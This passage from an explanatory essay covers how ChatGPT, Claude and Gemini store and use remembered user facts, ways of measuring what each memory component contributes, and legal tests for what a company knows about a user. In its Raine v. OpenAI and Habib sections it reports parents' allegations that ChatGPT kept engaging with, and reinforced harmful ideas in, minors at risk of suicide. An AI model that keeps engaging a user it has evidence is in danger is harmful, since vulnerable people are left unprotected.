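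In business accounts, the product can store facts that neither the chat model nor the user can access. If an organisation's owner turns memory off, Claude stops using the existing entries but doesn't delete them. Employees can't view or delete their entries while memory is off, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns memory back on.

Gemini generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights" from past chats. Deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it this way and, as Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* explains, also removes it from the activity record. Facts that a user has asked Gemini to save are separate. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "I don't own a car" as an example, and Gemini keeps such facts until the user deletes them.

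A test immediately after a deletion can give a misleading result, because when a user deletes an email from Gmail, the change may take days to affect Gemini's replies. Google also keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, after disconnecting them from the user's account. The context for a reply can include the user's precise location, but Gemini's activity record keeps only a general area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

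| Component | What reaches the chat model | What can remain after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's saved memories | Entries that seem relevant | Mentions in past chats |
| ChatGPT's ads data | Nothing, unless the user shares an ad | The chats themselves |
| Claude's topic files | Remembered topics | The original chats, which a search may find |
| Claude's past chats | Whatever a search finds | Memory entries made from them |
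| Gemini's past chats | Relevant chats and insights | Facts the user asked Gemini to save |
| Gemini's connected apps | Content that helps with a request | Effects on replies for some days |

The labels under a reply do not always correctly identify which of these components contributed to it. Google warns that Gemini sometimes shows the "Previous chats" label by mistake.

### Taking one component away

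A *removal test* measures what a component contributes to an ability. The tester gives the product a set of tasks, removes or empties one component, changes nothing else, and repeats the tasks. If the results are as good as before, the product did not need that component for those tasks.

The result of removing a component depends on which ability one tests. In the lease example, removing the school note would change the answer about the lease but leave the account's restrictions in place. Removing the age classifier would affect the restrictions but not the answer.

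The result of a removal test also depends on the tasks chosen. OpenAI compared ordinary replies with and without its safety summaries, the short notes about earlier signs of danger, and found no meaningful preference among users. A removal test that used only ordinary conversations would make the summaries seem to do nothing. In tests where the danger became clear only across several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses in GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The updates included extra training as well as the summaries, so these figures don't isolate the summaries' contribution.

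Even with well-chosen tasks, removing one component at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose an assistant has a file of saved notes and a tool that searches past chats. Testers ask it 100 times to suggest a restaurant for a vegetarian user and count the suitable suggestions. The assistant succeeds 20 times by luck with neither component and 90 times with both, so together they add 70 successes.

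| How the fact is stored | Neither | Notes only | Search only | Both | Loss without notes | Loss without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components contain "vegetarian" | 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| The notes say "eats what her sister eats", and a past chat says the sister is vegetarian | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 70 |

In the top row, the components duplicate each other, so removing either one alone changes nothing, while removing both reduces successes by 70. A tester who removed only one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither contributes. In the bottom row, the fact follows only from the two records combined, so removing either component reduces successes by 70. Adding those two losses gives 140, twice the real gain from having both components.

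### Averaging over all combinations

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, corrects both totals. It averages a component's contribution over every possible order of adding the components.

When the notes and the search tool duplicate each other, the notes add 70 if they come first and nothing if they come second. When the assistant needs both, the notes add nothing if they come first and 70 if they come second. The notes therefore average 35 in each case, as does the search tool, and the two values add up to the real gain of 70.

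The Shapley values are therefore the same for two different products. A user who wants the assistant to forget a duplicated fact must delete it from both places, whereas deleting either record is enough if the fact depends on both. The *dividend* distinguishes these cases. It is the part of the result that a group of components creates jointly and that no smaller group within it creates. In the top row, each component alone adds 70, and their joint dividend is −70 because adding the second one gains nothing. In the bottom row, each alone adds nothing, and their joint dividend is 70. A component's Shapley value is its own dividend plus an equal share of the joint one. For the notes, that is 70 − 35 = 35 in the top row and 0 + 35 = 35 in the bottom row.

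Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a result for every combination of components. Two components have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. Users of commercial products may not be able to test even four. Claude has separate settings for memory and for searching past chats, so a paying user should be able to try all four combinations. But on ChatGPT accounts with separate settings for saved memories and chat history, turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, so users can't test chat history alone.

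Without a result for chat history alone, the contribution of the saved memories is uncertain. Suppose the assistant succeeds 20 times with neither component, 90 times with saved memories alone, and 90 times with both. The Shapley value of the saved memories is 35 if the assistant would also succeed 90 times with chat history alone, but 70 if it would succeed only 20 times. A tester could try to get this result by deleting all the saved memories while leaving the setting on, but ChatGPT might save new ones during the test.

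### What a retrieval log can determine

A company cannot always replace such experiments with its *retrieval log*, a record of which stored memories the product used on each occasion and whether it succeeded. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that if a product always retrieves the same number of memories, no log, however long, can determine any memory's Shapley value. Many products do retrieve a fixed number, picking the few memories that seem most relevant to the request.

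Behnam's simplest example has four memories, and the product retrieves each possible pair once. Suppose the chance of success is a baseline plus the values of the two memories retrieved. With a baseline of 20 percentage points, and memories A and B worth 10 and 20, the predicted success rate for that pair is 50%. A baseline of 40 with A worth nothing and B worth 10 also predicts 50%. If we lower the values of C and D by 10 as well, the predictions for all six pairs stay the same. From the log, we can tell that B is worth 10 points more than A, but not whether A is worth anything. We could determine all four values if the product also retrieved a single memory once and three memories once.

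Another problem with many benchmarks for AI memory is that each question comes with its own memories and the system answers it only once. Such a question can determine the value of at most one memory. Behnam examined 14 standard benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none determined the value of any memory. Existing methods still assign a number to every memory.

Behnam's method, LEDGER, reports which memories' values the log determines and labels the rest undetermined. It also varies how many memories the system retrieves, so that later logs contain more information. On a version of the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA in which all questions used the same memory store, the share of memories with a determined value rose from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo, another benchmark.

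The proof may not apply to ChatGPT, which searches past chats only when this seems likely to help and might retrieve a different number of items each time. Engineers can also measure an undetermined value by withholding the memory in some conversations and comparing the results. But if a product always retrieves the same number of items, the company can't show from its log alone that deleting a particular note about a user would make no difference.

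### Facts in summaries and facts in weights

All these products supply remembered facts to the model as text. A company could instead train those facts into the model's weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) compares such training with repeated summarising, which coding assistants use when a conversation becomes too long.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten long conversations about software projects and extracted 1,146 test questions from them. For the summaries, each conversation was compressed to about a sixth of its length, and around 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project were added. This was done three times. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was then given the result and asked about the original conversation.

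For the weights, Claude extracted facts from the original and later conversations, then wrote about 20 short practice dialogues for each. Dennis and colleagues used the dialogues to train an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, for the same Qwen model. The trained model answered the questions without any of the conversation in its context. The table gives the percentage of answers Claude judged correct.

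| What the questions covered | Number of questions | No information | Summaries after three rounds | Trained into weights | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's preferences | 184 | 31.8 | 62.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Lessons from earlier mistakes | 154 | 9.1 | 36.3 | 74.6 | 93.0 |
| Project facts | 808 | 7.7 | 31.5 | 78.2 | 89.3 |
| All questions | 1,146 | 11.8 | 36.8 | 80.4 | 90.1 |

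The 62.0% and 94.3% figures cover only questions about how the user likes to work, such as whether the assistant should run tests before declaring a change finished. The model got 31.8% of these right with no information about the user, probably because many developers have the same preferences. The summaries therefore preserved only about half of the accuracy gained from having the whole conversation, and about a third across all questions.

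The comparison favours the weights in one respect. Claude extracted the training facts directly from the conversations, making three passes to catch anything it had missed, while the summaries were compressed repeatedly. Storing the extracted facts as searchable notes would be closer to the memory in ChatGPT or Claude, but the main comparison doesn't include this. The conversations were also synthetic, and the same model wrote them, set the questions, produced the training material and judged the answers.

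Training facts into weights would change where a product keeps its knowledge of a user. The trained Qwen model could answer without any notes or transcripts, so emptying the memory store would not stop it from answering. An adapter is separate from the main model, so the company could delete one user's adapter without affecting anyone else. To delete a single fact, the company might have to train a new adapter without it.

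### Profiles that show in an assistant's choices

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that outsiders can recover some of the information a personalised assistant uses, even without access to its stored profile. They can do this because that information affects the assistant's visible choices. For example, if an assistant keeps choosing vegetarian food without being told to, that is some evidence that it is acting on a fact about its user.

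The finding held on three commercial memory services and a personal agent, as well as on research benchmarks. Outsiders could still recover much of the information after the assistant's responses were filtered, and stronger protection made the assistant less useful. The information they recover is the product's representation of the user, which may be wrong.

### How people react to inferences about them

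ChatGPT's memory page mostly lists facts that users have mentioned, and people rarely see what a model could infer from those facts. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows such inferences with the messages behind them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States rated 215 inferences about themselves. Each participant chose up to six that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive ones they had not chosen.

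The participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.17 for intrusive inferences that didn't surprise them.

Some of the mistakes came from treating the content of a task or another person's messages as information about the user. The tool took details from a pasted job description as facts about the applicant. Other participants objected to inferences from messages that someone else had written on a shared account, as the sibling in the lease example might.

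One participant exclaimed, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she saw an inference from the researchers' tool that she might be socially isolated. ChatGPT may never have made that inference. The study shows how people feel about conclusions a model could draw from their chats, but it cannot show which ones ChatGPT has drawn or stored.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers choosing ads, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. ChatGPT's advertising falls between the first two categories, because OpenAI's own system uses the information to choose the ads and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. The study doesn't show whether people would feel about this as they do about the AI company or as they do about advertisers, because its questions did not separate who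 has the information from what they use it for.

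## Court cases and regulations that decide who knew what about a user

Companies have separate departments, much as chatbots have separate components, and courts have often had to decide what such a company knew. Guilt for many crimes depends on what the defendant knew, and so do some contract claims and some duties towards children. A company has no mind to examine, so judges and legislators look for a substitute, such as what one employee knew, what several employees knew between them, what a programmer knew, or the arrival of a particular piece of data. They choose the substitute for a practical purpose, so a ruling that a company knew a fact may decide who has to pay without showing that anyone had worked that fact out.

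### Adding up what employees know

American courts normally treat a corporation as knowing whatever its employees learn in doing their jobs. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay on corporate crime, traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision and describes how managers who wanted to avoid criminal liability could exploit a gap in it by dividing their staff into units so that no single employee knew all the facts.

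The federal appeals court in Boston addressed that gap in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

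The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the customer and two head tellers. On appeal, the bank argued that the trial judge's instruction had invited the jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. Judge Bownes rejected this argument, reasoning that large companies divide each operation among many people, so what those people know together is what the company knows about the operation.

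This *collective knowledge doctrine* resembles distributed knowledge in logic, and it conflicts with Lackey's view that a group cannot know what none of its members knows. Taken literally, the doctrine adds up only what employees know, so it would attribute no knowledge to the company in the lease example, where no employee has read either the school note or the family plan. A court could extend it to stored records, since Bownes's reasoning about divided operations fits two databases as well as two tellers. It would then have to decide whether a company knows everything that follows from its files, including conclusions that nobody has had reason to draw.

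The offence required the bank to have acted wilfully as well as with knowledge. The jurors could find that it had done so if one employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had shown "flagrant" indifference to its obligations. To judge its indifference, they could consider how the bank had informed its staff about the law and checked that they followed it. The trial judge did not let them combine different employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty intention.

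The case is also weaker support for pooling than its fame suggests, because one employee of the bank may have known everything that mattered. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because the man was "a good customer". The jury acquitted the head teller, but the appeals court treated the testimony as evidence of the bank's intent.

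Courts have used the doctrine only sporadically since, according to Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply it to a claim of fraud against the government. The court held that adding up employees' knowledge would punish the company for a loose form of constructive knowledge, roughly what it ought to have known, which the statute did not cover.

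In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis objects more broadly that corporate law treats knowledge like any other mental state and applies one doctrine to every corporation, although the practical importance of knowledge varies with a company's size and industry. Under a rule that simply adds up the information a company holds, an AI company that stored the conversations of a billion people would know more with every message, whether or not it could retrieve any of them.

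### Looking to the programmer

Software can also make a contract when no employee is watching. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a trading company knew when only its program had acted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's program had too little market data to calculate a price, so it used one its programmer had entered in advance, ten bitcoins for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software accepted that price on behalf of customers whose positions it was closing. Quoine later reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

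Under the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, a party may escape a contract if it was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew of the mistake. Here, as *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, the programs had made the contracts without human thought, so people learned of the mistake only afterwards. The majority therefore looked to the programmer's state of mind. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* describes the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The majority also considered what he learned after writing the program and before the contract was made.

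The majority found that B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge. He had chosen the price as a precaution in case market data ran short. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades.

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it made little sense to search a programmer's past thoughts for knowledge of an event that nobody had foreseen. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning the circumstances, and he thought such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

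The two tests give different results in the lease example. The engineer who set the age cut-off at 0.6 knew that it would restrict some minors and some adults, but had never heard of this user, so under the majority's test, the company would not have known that the user is 17. A reasonable person who saw the school note beside the family plan would conclude that the user is 17. Lord Mance's test could therefore attribute to the company a conclusion that exists nowhere in its staff or software. That may be a fair way to decide who bears a loss, but it describes what an imaginary observer would conclude rather than what the company knew.

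The majority's approach fits a chat model less well than it fits an age cut-off. The judges were considering deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and the trial judge had expressly set aside artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own. No engineer wrote a rule for answering questions about leases, and the model may answer the same question differently tomorrow. Its developers' expectations are evidence of the risks they accepted, but almost no evidence of what the model had inferred from one conversation.

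### Flagged messages in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* contains allegations, not findings, but it is unusually useful here because it describes several components of the product separately.

The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image while their son used ChatGPT. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. The last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. According to the parents, the chat model kept responding throughout, and OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

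If these allegations are true, the product held strong evidence in several places. But a moderation score indicates only whether a message contains a certain kind of content, and a novelist or a worried friend could write messages that score above 90%. Concluding that the person typing was in danger required analysing the messages together, along with his age and the increase over time. The parents allege that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations in this way and that such an analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs. That phrase describes a conclusion the company could have drawn. The analysis corresponds to the unwritten program in the lease example, except that the parents say OpenAI already had the tool.

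This case also differs from the lease example, where the chat model never receives the family plan. Here the chat model received the conversations themselves, so it had much of the evidence behind the moderation scores even if it never received the scores. An investigator would need to establish when the software produced each score, which components received it, and what was in the chat model's context at the time. Scores calculated afterwards would show what the software could detect, but not that it had detected anything while he was alive.

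In its answer to the suit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it, arguing that the full chat history shows another cause, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Although this defence is about causation, it also makes it harder to argue that the chat model registered nothing, because referrals to help are a response to signs of distress. But a model can produce such a referral in reaction to single words, so even a hundred referrals would not establish that it represented the user as a person in lasting danger.

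A jury could hold OpenAI liable on some of the parents' claims without deciding whether any component knew that this user was at risk. The claims include strict liability for a defective design, which does not require the manufacturer to have known of the defect, and negligence, which depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen and done. A jury could also find that OpenAI knew of the risk and still reject a claim because the parents had not proved causation.

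The case remains unresolved. A California court has coordinated it with other suits in San Francisco as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published the order in June. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) reports that the families still don't know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

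In a similar suit, the parents of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas despite "being aware" that he was 15, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The phrase could mean that his age appeared in the conversation, in a memory note or on the account. Each possibility would require different evidence and point to a different failure.

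### An account that employees had reviewed

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without informing the police. Whether anyone at the company knew of the danger signs is not the main dispute in the litigation over the shooting.

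In the lawsuits covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that an automated system flagged the attacker's account for gun violence and attack planning, and that a safety team reviewed it and recommended a referral to the police. They say company leaders overruled the team and closed the account, and that the attacker then registered a new one. In the suits Bond describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team for the decision. OpenAI denies this and says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the community for the failure to report the account.

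If employees did review the conversations, the company knew what the account contained, under the ordinary rule that what employees learn at work counts as the company's knowledge. Showing this does not require the collective knowledge doctrine. It is less certain whether the employees knew an attack would happen, because a reviewer can know that someone has written about violence, and believe that the threat is credible, without knowing that the person will carry it out.

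The second account again raises the problem of unjoined records. The company had a file on the old account and new messages under a different registration. Even if it knew the first user was dangerous, it might not have known the second user was the same person. Whether any program or employee had connected the two accounts is a question of fact, and the answer could change from month to month.

In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 suits over a shooting (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). It argued mainly that it had no duty to warn the police. California law can require psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI's lawyers argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with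 chatbots, and that the law on defective products does not apply to ChatGPT because it is an online service.

In the one argument that bears on what it knew, OpenAI pointed out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 daily use had fallen from about 30 messages to about three. This could count against the claim that the company could have predicted an attack on that school. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the company knew the user was dangerous in general, since a person can be dangerous without naming a place.

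Ignorance and lack of duty are also separate defences in the suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued both that it could not have known what the attacker planned and that it had no duty to warn. If a court accepts only the argument about duty, OpenAI wins even if it knew about the plan.

On 3 December 2026, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases ordered the release of the chat logs with limited redactions. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor" and was struggling with mental health issues. The logs can show what the chat model received and how it replied, but it will take the company's internal records to establish what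 the classifiers reported and who read those reports. A hearing on OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia is due on 17 December.

### When a company counts as knowing a user's age

Statutes about children often state what kind of knowledge triggers a duty. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 US federal law, protects children under 13. It applies to operators of online services aimed at children and to any other operator with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child. The Act does not define "actual knowledge".

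The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, says in its guidance that an operator has actual knowledge if it asks for and receives information that lets it determine the user's age. An operator of a general service does not have to investigate its users' ages. If a child announces their age in a public post and nobody in the organisation is aware of it, the operator may lack actual knowledge. It may have that knowledge if it monitors posts, if a responsible member of staff sees the post, or if a parent reports it.

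The role of responsible staff resembles that of Lackey's operative members, but the idea of monitoring is harder to apply to an assistant. A chat model processes every message, and a classifier may scan them all for signs of the user's age. If this counts as monitoring, a child's remark about being 11 could give the company actual knowledge within seconds. If a human has to read the remark, the company could process millions of such remarks without gaining actual knowledge from any of them. It is even less clear whether a classifier's estimate would count as actual knowledge, since the child may never have stated an age.

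Under an actual-knowledge rule, a company can also benefit from not asking. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it collected children's data without taking appropriate steps to assess whether users were children (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They based some of their claims on state privacy law. Such an allegation concerns what a company should have found out, so proving it would not establish that the company knew any particular child's age.

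California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. If the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, take reasonable measures to prevent certain sexual content, and by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. These duties depend on what the operator knows, but the statute does not define knowing, so it leaves open whether a sentence in the chat model's context or a classifier's score is enough. The statute also requires a protocol on suicidal thoughts regardless of the user's age, so an operator cannot avoid that requirement by claiming not to know how old the user is.

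AB 1043, another Californian law, is far more specific. As enacted in 2025, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires operating systems to prompt for a user's birth date or age during account setup on a device. The system then sends apps a signal with one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. A developer that receives the signal is "deemed to have actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it wilfully disregards the signal. That knowledge applies across every platform where the user can reach the app.

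This rule differs from philosophical accounts of knowledge because a developer can be "deemed" to know a user's age even if nobody at the company reads the signal, no component uses it, or it is false. If a parent enters the wrong year, the developer may be deemed to have actual knowledge that a 17-year-old is an adult. However, a developer with "clear and convincing" internal information that the signal is wrong must rely on that information instead.

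In the lease example, the school note and the family plan together would be strong evidence against an "adult" signal, if both were accurate and current. The statute does not settle whether information counts as internal and convincing before anyone has combined it. The classifier's score of 0.7 would probably not meet the standard, because American courts usually take "clear and convincing" to mean highly probable.

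The table applies the legal tests to the original example, in which the two records stay separate. Courts developed some of these tests for crimes or contracts, so those results are analogies, not predictions.

| Test | What would have to exist | Does the company know the user is under 18? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective knowledge doctrine | Employees who have learned both records between them | No, unless a court extends the doctrine to databases |
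| Majority in *Quoine* | A programmer with the relevant knowledge | No |
| Dissent in *Quoine* | Facts from which a reasonable person would draw the conclusion | Yes, if the court considers both records together |
| SB 243 | An operator that "knows", in an undefined sense | Uncertain |
| AB 1043 | A signal for the bracket 16 or 17 | Only once the app receives the signal |

The tests give different answers because they allocate different risks. AB 1043 makes it pointless for a developer to ignore a signal, which is a sensible aim for a law that protects children. But a developer could comply by restricting the account without passing the age to the chat model, in which case the company would legally know the user's age but the model would not.

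### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead covers *personal data*, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The school note, the family plan and the age score all qualify because the company has linked them to an account. The dispute is over whether the weights of a language model trained on text about people also qualify.

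In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relations among them into numbers, which the authority did not think held information about individuals in the sense the law requires. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but argued that such attacks can take disproportionate effort.

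The authority separated the model from the system around it, which includes the user interface, the inputs and the outputs. If an assistant produces a false statement about someone, that person can exercise their rights against the company that runs the system, but cannot demand that the company correct or erase the model itself. On this view, merely storing a model falls outside the GDPR, even if its developer broke the law by training it on personal data.

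The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that models trained on personal data are not anonymous in every case, and that authorities must examine each one. For a model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must be insignificant:

- the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
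- the probability that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident

An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

This makes the question partly experimental. The email addresses and phone numbers that Subramani and colleagues recovered from Pythia would count against treating the model as anonymous, though an authority would also consider how easily someone without the training text could recover them. The Board saw a clearer case in models designed to provide information about particular people, giving the example of a model tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it. An adapter trained on facts about a single user, like the one Dennis and colleagues tested, would probably fall into the same group.

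Two copyright rulings in November 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics, because simple prompts could retrieve them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training images, because it did not store them. The laws and the models differed, so neither ruling settles whether weights contain personal data. But the Munich court accepted that a work can be present in a model even if no part of the file looks like a copy.

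The EU's highest court has made whether data counts as personal depend more on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025, it decided that data with names replaced by codes may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people, but not for a recipient that cannot. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. By this reasoning, the same model weights could in principle be personal data for a developer that has the means to identify the people they concern, but not for someone who only stores a copy.

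Even if a model's weights contain personal data, the model doesn't necessarily know anything about the people that data describes. Nobody can know something false, but false information can be personal data under the GDPR, which gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. A note that wrongly describes the 17-year-old as an adult is personal data as soon as the company stores it.

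The dispute affects what a company has to do when someone wants a fact removed. On Hamburg's view, the company could filter the fact out of the assistant's answers and leave the weights unchanged. If the weights contain personal data, a filter may not be enough, and the company may have to retrain the model or show that nobody is reasonably likely to get the fact out of it.
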